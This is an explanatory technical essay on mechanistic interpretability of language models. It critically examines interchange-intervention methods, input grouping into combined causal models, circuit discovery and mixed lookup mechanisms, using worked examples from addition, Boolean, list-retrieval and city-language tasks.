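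So if the search finds a group of several hundred inputs at a threshold of 0.9 or more, the failures are not randomly scattered. Pîslar and colleagues' method can therefore provide evidence that a swap's success depends on which inputs take part, which the partial scores alone cannot do. This is a weaker claim than saying the layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

Some inputs may be more robust than others to small errors in the swapped values. The network might give the correct sum a probability of nearly 1 on one input and only slightly more than neighboring sums on another, so a small error would change the answer only on the second input. Suppose the layer represents X+Y for every input, and the chance of a successful swap is the product of a reliability score for the base and one for the source. Half the inputs score 0.99 and half score 0.66. The overall IIA is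 0.825 × 0.825, or 68 percent again. Among the reliable half, 98 percent of swaps succeed, so at a threshold of 0.95 the search would find a group containing at least half the inputs. The remaining inputs would look like exceptions to X+Y, although the layer represents X+Y for them too.

The sizes of the individual groups can help distinguish these explanations more than the total strength does. If many of the inputs outside the X+Y group form a large group for Y+Z, fragile answers are a poor explanation, because the same fragility would also interfere with swaps of Y+Z. If most of them are assigned to the trivial model, robustness explains the result about as well as a change of quantity does.

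The search also selects and scores the groups on the same graph, which can inflate their scores. In the random graph above, every pair has a 68 percent chance of success, yet the search could find a group of about 49 inputs with an IIA of 0.9. The usual remedy is to score the groups on new inputs, but the addition task has only 1,000 inputs, all already in the graph. One could instead train DAS again from a different starting rotation, choose the groups with one alignment and score them with the other. Groups whose high scores depended on chance features of one subspace would then lose much of their advantage.

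### Perfect groups from a swap that does nothing

Pîslar and colleagues' algorithm, as they describe it, does not require that some swaps change the output. Without this requirement, a completely useless alignment can have perfect groups, and combining several useless alignments makes the total larger.

Suppose the subspace for X has no effect on the network, so swapping it never changes the base's answer. The test for X still succeeds whenever the base and source have the same X. The 100 inputs with X = 1, which are 10 percent of the input space, therefore form a perfect group. The same applies to Y and Z. For X+Y, the 100 inputs where X+Y = 11 form a perfect group even if the alignment is useless.

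These groups overlap only partly. If the combined model uses the groups X = 1, Y = 1 and Z = 1, it covers every input that contains a 1, which is 1,000 − 9³ = 271 inputs. In the other 729 inputs, all three numbers are between 2 and 10. Two of the numbers add up to 12 in 217 of these, so groups for X+Y = 12, Y+Z = 12 and X+Z = 12 can cover them. The combined model then has perfect faithfulness and a strength of 0.488, and none of its swaps has any effect.

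Swaps at layer 7 clearly change some answers, since the scores for X+Y are well above chance. But swaps that have no effect can still add inputs to the combined model. Suppose the X+Y group contains 800 inputs and the network has already finished adding for the remaining 200. A swap of X might then have no effect on those 200, and about 20 of them would share any particular value of X. The combined model would gain about 20 inputs for X even though the layer no longer represents it. So the extra inputs that combinations cover, compared with single causal models, are weak evidence until we know how many come from swaps that were supposed to change the answer.

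### The Boolean task

Pîslar and colleagues repeated the analysis on a logic task, where the same problem is more serious. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate expressions of the form

$$OP_1\,(\,OP_2(X)\ B\ OP_3(Y)\,)$$

where X and Y are each true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates what follows it or leaves it unchanged. Six two-way choices give 64 possible inputs, and the fine-tuned network gets all of them right.

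There are two obvious ways to solve the task. One is to work from the inside out, computing X′ = OP₂(X) and Y′ = OP₃(Y), combining them with B, and applying OP₁ last. The other is to use De Morgan's laws to move the outer negation inward first, so that "not (not X and Y)" becomes "X or not Y". This second method has intermediate quantities that the first doesn't, such as V = OP₁(X′), the left side after the outer operator has been applied. Pîslar and colleagues wrote a causal model for each quantity in either method, including the original inputs and operators, and tested the models with DAS. They chose layer 10 for the detailed analysis because the scores begin to differ there, with X scoring lower than X′.

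| Causal models at layer 10 | Share of inputs covered at 100% faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Any of X, OP₂, X′ or V alone | at most about 50% |
| X and X′ combined | 75% |
| OP₂ and X′ combined | 75% |
| OP₂ and V combined | 88% |

At a threshold of 0.8, every causal model and every combination covers all the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues take the results to confirm their findings on the addition task.

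However, the output has only two possible values, so a random answer is right half the time, and a swap that does nothing is right more often. Swapping X should change the answer only if X differs between base and source and the other side of the expression doesn't already settle the result ("False and ..." is false whatever follows). Each condition holds half the time, so the correct answer changes for only a quarter of pairs, and an alignment for X whose swaps do nothing has an IIA of about 75 percent. The same calculation gives 75 percent for OP₂, X′ and V.

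The groups at 100 percent faithfulness are also close to what useless alignments would produce. If swapping X has no effect, the 32 inputs where X is true form a perfect group, and no larger one is possible. That is 50 percent of the inputs, the most that the single causal models reached. If swapping X′ has no effect either, its causal model can cover the 16 inputs where X is false and X′ is true. The combination then covers 48 inputs, or 75 percent, which is the figure Pîslar and colleagues report for X with X′. The calculation for OP₂ with X′ is the same.

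The match doesn't prove that the swaps at layer 10 had no effect. Every causal model covers all 64 inputs at a threshold of 0.8, so each must have an overall IIA of at least 0.8, which is somewhat better than doing nothing. The combination of OP₂ and V covers 56 inputs, and two useless alignments could cover only 48, so at least one of these swaps must change some answers. But the step from 50 to 75 percent is not by itself evidence that the network represents X for some inputs and X′ for others.

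The convergence at 0.8 means even less here than in the addition task, because a useless alignment for X could cover 55 of the 64 inputs at that threshold. DAS also searched 256 dimensions for a task with only 64 inputs. It trained on 4,096 examples, which equals the number of ordered pairs of inputs, so there was hardly any opportunity to test an alignment on pairs it had not trained on.

### Swaps between groups

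The search scores each causal model only on swaps within its own group, which can leave out most possible swaps. In the split by the size of X, the X+Y and Y+Z groups each contain 30 percent of the inputs, and the trivial model's group contains the other 40 percent. Swaps within the X+Y and Y+Z groups each make up 9 percent of all pairs. A hypothesis with a strength of 0.6 is therefore tested on only 18 percent of the possible swaps, not counting those within the trivial model's group.

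Swaps between groups would test whether the network treats the groups differently. For example, the base could be (5, 5, 9), for which the illustrative combined model uses Y+Z, and the source could be (2, 1, 4), for which it uses X+Y. Swapping the variable for X+Y should have no effect, because the combined model doesn't use that variable for this base, so the predicted answer is still 19. If the network instead output 3 + 9 = 12, later layers would be using X+Y on an input that the combined model had placed in the Y+Z group.

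The reverse swap has no predicted answer. With (2, 1, 4) as the base and (5, 5, 9) as the source, the variable for X+Y takes the null value, and adding Z = 4 to a null value is undefined. In a network, the swapped subspace always contains some numbers, which later layers will process, so there is no equivalent of a null value. A combined model would need an additional rule to make predictions for such swaps.

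It would also need to explain how the network switches between quantities. In the combined model, the values of X, Y and Z directly determine which variable the output rule uses. The later layers of a transformer have access only to the residual stream. If they treat 7 as X+Y on one input and 14 as Y+Z on another, the residual stream must contain something that distinguishes the two cases, such as separate subspaces for the two sums or a marker for the group. Pîslar and colleagues don't look for either.

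Li and colleagues' later method comes closer to testing this. They require at least 98 percent of the pairs in a group to succeed in both directions, and they report scores between groups as well as within them. They also train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. In the logic task described earlier, the groups did differ, but the difference seems to have come from testing for the wrong quantity.

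## Whether the groups of inputs reflect different computations

A search through enough successful and failed swaps will usually find some groups of inputs. The groups explain something about the network only if a rule predicts which group a new input belongs to. Li and colleagues' method includes a search for such a rule.

### From groups to a rule

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as failed swaps.
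2. Choose a variable from the causal model and find an alignment for it, for example with DAS.
3. Build a graph of swaps for a sample of inputs, as in the addition analysis, but draw an edge only if the swaps in both directions succeed. Extract a group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs have an edge, remove it and repeat. The inputs left at the end form the last group.
4. Train a classifier to predict the group of an input that was not in the sample.

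The search in step 3 is greedy, like the one Pîslar and colleagues used for combined models. It starts separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs, adds whichever input keeps the share of edges highest, and returns the largest group it finds.

The classifier can use either features that a person has labeled, such as whether a particular comparison is true, or the network's activations. For the activations, Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero on any given input. They trained the classifier on 80 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

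This last step addresses a weakness of the addition analysis, which selected and scored its groups on the same graph. If the search had formed a group from swaps that worked by chance, nothing about a new input would predict whether it belonged to that group. A classifier that does clearly better than always naming the largest group is therefore evidence that the grouping is real. It doesn't show that the layer represents different things in each group, since the groups could differ in some other way.

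### A mixture produced by a missing variable

The logic task described earlier, "(A and B) or C", shows why. Each input has six symbols. A is true if the third and fifth differ, B is true if the first and sixth differ, and C is true if the second and fourth are the same. Each prompt gave five solved examples before the question, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 small answered 99.7 percent of the test questions correctly. It could have got these answers by computing "(A or C) and (B or C)" instead, which always has the same value.

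The trivial model can fail here, unlike in the addition experiment. Li and colleagues ran DAS at one layer and one token position at a time, using a one-dimensional subspace, so a swap may miss part of what determines the answer. The trivial model scored almost perfectly at the last position, but only about 0.78 at the earlier position in layer 7.

Suppose C is the only relevant value at the earlier position. After a swap, the network combines the source's C with the base's "A and B", but the trivial model predicts the source's complete answer. The table shows when the network's output matches that prediction, if A, B and C are each true half the time.

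| "A and B" on the base | "A and B" on the source | Network's output | Predicted output | Share of all pairs | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | source's C | source's C | 9/16 | 100% |
| true | true | true | true | 1/16 | 100% |
| true | false | true | source's C | 3/16 | 50% |
| false | true | source's C | true | 3/16 | 50% |

The successful swaps add up to 13/16 of all pairs, which is the expected score of 0.81 mentioned earlier. The swap graph would contain two complete groups, one with the 75 percent of inputs where "A and B" is false and one with the other 25 percent. Only a quarter of the pairs between the groups would have an edge, because both swaps succeed only if C is true on both inputs.

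The groups would appear only because the causal model leaves out "A and B". Someone with only the graph might mistakenly conclude that this position represents the final answer for three quarters of the inputs and something else for the rest.

The smaller group also provides weak evidence, because the answer is true for all its members, so no swap within the group should change it. In the larger group, half of the swaps should change the answer.

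The position numbers support this explanation. Li and colleagues located C at position 77, A at position 78 and the combined value "A and B" at position 81. If every symbol and comma takes one position and the equals sign is at 81, position 77 is the comma after the fourth symbol. Causal attention prevents that position from using information from the fifth and sixth symbols, and A and B each depend on one of them, so the network could have computed C there but not the final answer.

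Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the truth values of A, B and C and another on sparse autoencoder features from the aligned position. Both predicted the groups of unseen inputs, and their predictions largely agreed. The first classifier gives a clear rule that membership depends on "A and B". The second classifier's success is harder to explain if the numbering above is right, because the truth of A and B cannot be determined from activations at position 77. Always naming the larger group would be correct for about 75 percent of inputs, so some of the agreement between the classifiers could come from the unequal group sizes.

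### Recovering the steps

The rule for the groups suggests which variable to add to the causal model. Li and colleagues added "A and B" and searched for it in the same way. They found a nearly perfect alignment at position 81 in layer 7 and a partial one at position 78 in layer 5. When they grouped the inputs for the partial alignment, A was false throughout the main group, so they split "A and B" into separate variables for A and B. This gave them the complete hierarchy, in which A and B determine "A and B", which is then combined with C.

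They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent formula, which never computes "A and B". The nearly perfect alignment is good evidence for this but, like a high score for X+Y, it does not prove that the network has already combined the two values.

The second round of grouping is weaker evidence than the first. If A is false for every member of a group, "A and B" is also false for every member, so swapping its value within the group should not change the answer. Even over all inputs, a swap of "A and B" that does nothing succeeds 81 percent of the time, and a position that held only A would score just 87.5 percent. Li and colleagues also searched for A directly and found it at the same position and layer, which is better evidence for A.

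The same kind of mistake can happen with addition. Suppose layer 7 holds X+Y for every input, but the swap replaces only the units digit of the sum, as in the earlier example. The 630 inputs where X+Y is between 10 and 19 then form a perfect group. Swaps always fail between this group and the 360 inputs where X+Y is below 10. A combined model would assign the 630 inputs to X+Y and leave the remaining 370 to be explained by other causal models, even though the layer holds X+Y for those too.

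A missing variable produces groups this large only if it has few possible values. If a layer held only Z and a researcher tested it for the full sum, swaps would succeed when base and source had the same value of X+Y. There are 19 such values, and the largest group would contain 100 of the 1,000 inputs. Large groups at layer 7 would therefore suggest either that the missing variable is something like a carry, with two or three values, or that the layer really represents different things for different inputs. A rule that predicts which group an input belongs to could distinguish these explanations. If the inputs assigned to X+Y were mostly those with sums of at least 10, the missing tens digit would be the simpler explanation.

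### Groups of cities that speak the same language

The rule for the groups in the city-language experiment is obvious, but we can infer little about the representation from it. Li and colleagues used prompts about which language people in a city speak, from RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. The base and source prompts differed only in the city. They trained the subspace at the last token of the city's name in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B to transfer the source city's language without affecting answers about the city's country, continent, latitude, longitude or time zone.

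A classifier using sparse autoencoder features predicted with 90 percent accuracy whether an unseen city belonged to the English-speaking group, the Spanish-speaking group or the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that training collapsed the representation of language into a few coarse clusters.

The success rate of about 98 percent within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups is limited evidence that the groups reflect different computations. The search accepts only groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs succeed, so the method guarantees a rate about this high. More importantly, if both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after the swap is still English. A subspace with no effect on the network would therefore pass nearly every test within a language and fail nearly every test between languages. The classifier may have learned only to recognize English-speaking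 and Spanish-speaking cities.

This training could plausibly produce a subspace that has almost no effect. A city's language is closely tied to its country, so any swap that changes the language risks being penalized for also changing answers about the country. The subspace probably did have some effect, however. About 10 percent of pairs succeeded in both directions, while 14.3 percent of single swaps succeeded. A swap that does nothing succeeds in both directions or in neither, so if the two figures come from comparable cities, the gap between them means that some swaps changed the network's answer.

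Li and colleagues give two main limitations of their method. It needs a task and a candidate alignment to start from, so they describe it as a structured search through possible programs rather than a general way to interpret a network. Their experiments, including those on an entity-retrieval task, mostly test one variable at a time. With several interacting variables, small errors may add up until no large group of inputs passes the test.

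### One circuit for two mechanisms

Another way to look for separate computations is to find which parts of the network each input uses. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that is enough to produce some behavior. The components are usually feed-forward networks and attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to a later component.

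To find a circuit, researchers typically estimate how much each edge affects the network's output on each example, average these scores over a dataset, and keep the highest-scoring edges. They test the circuit by giving all other edges the values they take on an altered prompt, which removes the information needed for the answer. A common score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

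where $m$ is the margin by which the network prefers the correct answer to a wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge altered. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network. Scores can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. Papers on circuits call this score faithfulness, but it measures something different from IIA, because it involves no causal model and no prediction about a swap.

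Averaging over a dataset makes sense only if the network handles all the examples in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't by mixing examples from two tasks. In one task, the network reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and has to continue it with "Mary". In the other, it has to complete a repeated sequence of words. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small, where each circuit contains 5 percent of the network's edges.

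| Examples used to find the circuit | Recovery on the name task | Recovery on the sequence task |
|---|---|---|
| Name task only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence task only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half from each task | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Neither single-task circuit works well on the other task, which suggests that the network uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. About 39 percent of its edges are shared with only the name circuit, 32 percent with only the sequence circuit and 27 percent with both, while 2 percent are in neither. The mixed circuit appears to combine two mechanisms, which can't be seen from its recovery scores.

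The result was similar for two-number addition and the name task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The addition circuit recovered 0.92 on addition and 0.04 on names, the name circuit recovered 1.06 on names and 0.15 on addition, and the mixed circuit recovered 0.92 and 0.84. Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task pair with their main method of scoring edges, and every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. A cruder scoring method gave the same pattern in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit recovered 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the other task, so mixing does not always preserve both mechanisms.

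They then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kinds of names, and found a circuit for each variant. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its recovery on another variant was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

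The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, and none of them involved addition. Of the five addition pairs, all in Llama, three transferred in both directions and two in only one. In a mixture of two-number and three-number sums, a circuit found mainly from three-number sums worked for both kinds, while the other circuit worked only for two-number sums. This could mean that adding three numbers uses the mechanism for adding two, plus something more.

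Rai and colleagues propose clustering examples with similar patterns of edge scores before looking for circuits, which requires no hypothesis about intermediate quantities. The clusters separated different tasks completely. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, between 87 and 100 percent of examples fell into clusters dominated by a single variant, compared with 50 percent for a random split. The circuits from these clusters showed a clear division between the variants in four of the seven pairs, while those from random splits showed a division in two. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits, so the method seems to detect only the larger differences.

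### Different circuits for one computation

The opposite mistake is to infer two mechanisms from two circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. A network read a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C", with random words in place of the letters, and had to continue with D. The words came from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a control sample that followed their natural frequencies. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models in Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, for a total of 75 circuits. The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

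The circuits depended on the frequency band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 percent of their combined edges, while two from different bands shared 36.6 percent. The gap was in this direction and statistically reliable in all five models. But circuits extracted from the same band also varied considerably, and most of the structural difference between any two circuits had nothing to do with word frequency.

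Performance depended much less on the band. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on bands other than their own, average accuracy fell by only two or three percentage points. They also added edges from one band's circuit to the edges shared by all five conditions. In the five models, the improvement on other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as on the original band.

The added edges may not all be specific to a single band, although the paper describes them that way. In every model, the reported improvement equals the whole accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuit. This suggests that the added set contained every edge outside the shared core, including edges found in two, three or four conditions, which makes the high transfer less surprising. In another result that avoids this problem, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent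 of the gap in the four larger models, so almost none of it was left for edges unique to one band to close.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran swaps between bands, a test missing from the analysis of combined models. In the four larger models, at least 94 percent of swaps made the network give the source's answer, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within them. However, each swap replaced the whole vector at the final position, and the scores peaked in the later layers. As with the trivial model, such a swap succeeds once the vector contains the answer, however the network computed it. The result shows that later layers read the answer in the same way for all bands, but it is only weak evidence that earlier layers computed it in the same way.

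To check that their method doesn't always find good transfer, the researchers also tested it on networks with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or giving a memorized answer, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these networks, disabling attention in the upper layers damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the feed-forward networks did the reverse. Circuits for different rules shared 21 percent of their combined edges, compared with 79 percent for circuits for the same rule. Adding edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this different.

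In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the circuits also differed in structure, and using them across bands caused little loss. The evidence still comes from one family of fairly small models and one way of varying the inputs. In the copying task, advantages of around one or two percentage points could have gone undetected.

Word frequency did affect when the models reached their answers. According to the logit lens, predictions settled 61 to 72 percent of the way through the network for common words and 78 to 90 percent for rare ones. Swaps at a layer between these points could therefore divide the inputs into groups by timing alone, even though the circuit tests found no difference in mechanism. The same may be happening with GPT-2 small's partial sums.

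### Testing the groups against each other

Together, the two studies imply that the number of circuits is not a reliable count of the mechanisms. One circuit with a high recovery score can contain two mechanisms, and two circuits that share few edges can carry out the same computation. Testing each circuit on the other group's inputs is more informative than comparing the circuits' edges, particularly if both circuits fail on them.

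Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92 percent accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands had only 72 percent on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Size cannot explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, because all their circuits contained the same share of the network's edges. In those cases, one variant may need an extra step, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

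A researcher could run a similar test on the addition network by extracting several circuits from the inputs assigned to X+Y and several from those assigned to Y+Z, then testing each circuit on the other group. If neither kind worked on the other group, the case for different computations would be much stronger. If both kinds worked, the groups might still differ in the order of addition, because the network could use the same components at different token positions to add X and Y first on some inputs and Y and Z first on others. Most circuit methods would miss this difference because they keep or remove an edge at all positions together. Detecting it would require circuits that specify positions as well as components.

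## Several mechanisms contributing to the same answer

A combined model uses exactly one causal model for each input. A network that worked like this would switch between mechanisms depending on the input. A network could instead run several mechanisms on the same input and add up their effects.

If a network blends, no division of the inputs can leave each group with a single variable that determines the answer.

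### Swaps that make the mechanisms disagree

All correct mechanisms give the same answer on ordinary inputs, so to find out which ones contributed, a researcher has to build swaps where each mechanism would give a different answer from the others.

For three-number addition (X+Y+Z), the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 5) work well because each of the eight hypotheses about what a vector carries predicts a different output. The researcher replaces only the vector at the equals sign in a middle layer with its source counterpart, so the other positions keep their base values. If that vector carries the finished sum, the output is 17. If it carries X+Y and later layers read Z from its own position, the output is 12 + 8 = 20. If it carries Y+Z, the output is 4 + 14 = 18, and if it carries nothing relevant, the output stays at 14. The predictions for X, Y, Z and X+Z are 13, 21, 11 and 10.

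A network that switches between mechanisms should put nearly all its probability on one of these answers in each swap, while one that blends them could raise the probability of two or more answers in the same swap or output a number between them.

Counting the top answers over many swaps isn't enough to tell whether the network switches between two mechanisms from input to input, or whether both compete on every input with slightly different results. Either could make 60 percent of swaps give 20 and 40 percent give 17. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) discards even more information.

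### Three ways to find an item in a list

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), the most detailed study of this kind, tests how language models look things up in a list. Each prompt is a list of clauses followed by a question about one of them. The table shows a base and a source from the paper.

| Clause | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
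| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They wrote three causal models for the lookup, each with one intermediate variable.

- The positional mechanism stores the number of the clause that the question is about, which is 4 on the base. It then outputs the item from that clause.
- The lexical mechanism stores the name in the question, Tim, and outputs the item from the clause that contains this name.
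- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, tea, and outputs the item if it can find it in the list.

Suppose the intermediate variable from the source is now swapped into the base. The source question is about clause 2, so the positional mechanism outputs jam, the item in clause 2 of the base. The lexical mechanism searches the base for Ann and outputs ale. The reflexive mechanism searches for pie and outputs it after finding it in clause 3. If the swap has no effect, the answer is still tea.

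Causal attention makes something like the reflexive mechanism necessary. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, Tim, comes before "tea" in its clause. The vector at "Tim" therefore can't contain any information about tea, so a search for the position associated with tea would not find Tim. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to Tim, which the network can pass on to the end of the prompt.

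The reflexive mechanism also resembles the trivial model, because its variable identifies the answer. A swap that copied the finished answer "pie" would give the same output. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the base. A finished answer would still work after the swap, but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The network did not output "cod" when the swap was made at the last layer before retrieval, but it did when the swap was made one layer later. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer, and the later result shows that the network could output a word missing from the base once that word had been retrieved.

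Blocking attention gave further evidence that the routes are separate. When the answer came first in its group, stopping the question's tokens from attending to the matching list item and the token just after it reduced accuracy to 6 percent. This drop is expected if the model used the reflexive mechanism, because the pointer has to come from the list. When the answer came in the middle of its group, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even when the question's tokens could not attend to any list item, which is consistent with the lexical mechanism because it needs only the name already in the question.

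### How the mix depends on position

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. They tested all nine on two tasks and two of the models on all ten tasks, one of which used groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". Most lists had 20 groups. Each swap replaced the whole vector at the last position, just before the network retrieved the answer.

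The positional mechanism dominated when the source question was about the first or last groups. In the middle of the list it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, so its share plotted against position forms a U-shaped curve. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions, but these were usually items from groups close to the one the positional mechanism predicted. The network seems to have represented the position only roughly.

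Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that as lists grew from 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle of the list. This may explain why earlier studies with two or three groups found only that mechanism. Padding shorter lists with filler text to the length of the 20-group prompts changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

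In the middle of the list, the other two mechanisms, reflexive and lexical, had more influence. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last. Both contributed when the answer came in the middle of the group.

### Predicting the output from all three mechanisms

To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a causal model that uses all three variables on every input. A language model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score for the item in group $i$ is

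$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and the curve's width $\sigma$ depends on the position in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single item by an amount that also depends on position.

Some made-up numbers show how this differs from switching. In the example with ale, jam, pie and tea, suppose the positional term adds 1, 2, 1 and 0 respectively, the lexical term adds 1.5 to ale, and the reflexive term adds 0.5 to pie. The totals are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 49, 29, 18 and 4 percent. The positional term favors jam, but ale wins because its positional score of 1 and lexical score of 1.5 together exceed jam's score of 2, which neither exceeds by itself.

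With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted them using Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on a task about musicians, with 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. They compared predicted and actual distributions on combinations not used in the fitting. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

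| Mechanisms in the causal model | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional and reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Positional and lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Lexical and reflexive | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
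| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper emphasizes that the full mixture averages 0.95, while position alone averages 0.44. But the 0.44 comes from a version that puts all its probability on one group, which does worse than spreading the probability equally. Position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84 if it can spread its probability over neighboring groups. Much of the improvement therefore comes from describing position as approximate. The other mechanisms still add a lot, especially the reflexive one when the answer comes first and the lexical one when it comes last.

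A high similarity doesn't by itself prove that the network blends the mechanisms on each input, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the distributions from the 150 swaps before fitting the formula. The average would be an even split between jam and ale if every swap gave an even split, but also if half of the swaps gave jam with certainty and the other half gave ale with certainty.

Two other results make blending a more likely explanation. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical peak grew and the positional peak shrank. If each swap had used only one mechanism, chosen regardless of the distance between the groups, the positional peak would not have shrunk.

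The second result comes from sources whose question or answer included an entity missing from the base, so the lexical or reflexive pointer had no target. The network then used position instead, with answers scattered around the predicted group. The positional information must therefore have been in the same vector as the pointers, which supports simultaneous representation. But a network that switched to position only after another mechanism had failed could produce the same result, so the distributions from individual swaps would still be useful.

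### The positional account by group

Li and colleagues applied their method for grouping inputs to the positional mechanism in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. They used the task about filling cups and glasses, with ten groups numbered 0 to 9, and replaced the whole vector at the last position in layer 15. The model answered over 98 percent of the questions correctly, but only 24 percent of pairs passed the swap test in both directions.

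The search placed most questions about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9 in the set of inputs for which the positional account holds, and left out most questions about groups 3 to 8. If questions about all ten groups are equally common, only 16 percent of pairs have both questions about these four groups, which helps explain the low overall figure.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict which new inputs belonged with the successful ones. A rule using only the group number selected inputs with an IIA of 90 percent, while a classifier using sparse autoencoder features from inside the network reached 98 percent. They conclude that the network's representations contain the distinction between the two sets of inputs, and that this distinction is finer than the group number. To compare the scores fairly, we would also need to know how many inputs each rule accepts, because a stricter rule can score higher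 by rejecting doubtful cases.

The experiments with conflicting swaps show that position still influences answers in the middle of the list, but is too imprecise to determine them reliably. Taken alone, the division between the edges and the middle looks like switching between two mechanisms, because a strict threshold like the one Li and colleagues used turns a gradual decline in precision into two separate sets.

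### Rough size and last digit

In the list task, each mechanism can produce an answer alone. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that skipped it. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the two-step route outweighed the shortcut at that intervention strength.

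In the same study, researchers trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku using more interpretable features, then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways, neither of which is enough on its own to produce the answer.

1. One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
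2. The other pathway works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The network combines the size estimate of 92 with the last digit, 5, to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method gives the right answer whenever the size estimate is off by less than 5.

This is an example of coarse representation, because neither pathway contains the full sum. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" each leave several possible answers. Suppose the base is 36 + 59 and the source is 42 + 21 = 63. Swapping only the last digit should give 93, and swapping only the size should give 65, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 63. The output should be 63 only if both are swapped. A researcher who tested one pathway for the full sum would therefore see many failures, even though the swaps had worked as the two-pathway account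 predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues confirmed part of this by changing features in the original model. One prompt was a list of academic citations in which the next token was the year 1995. The model could get this year by adding the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active here too. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed only the last digit of the predicted year, from 1995 to 1998.

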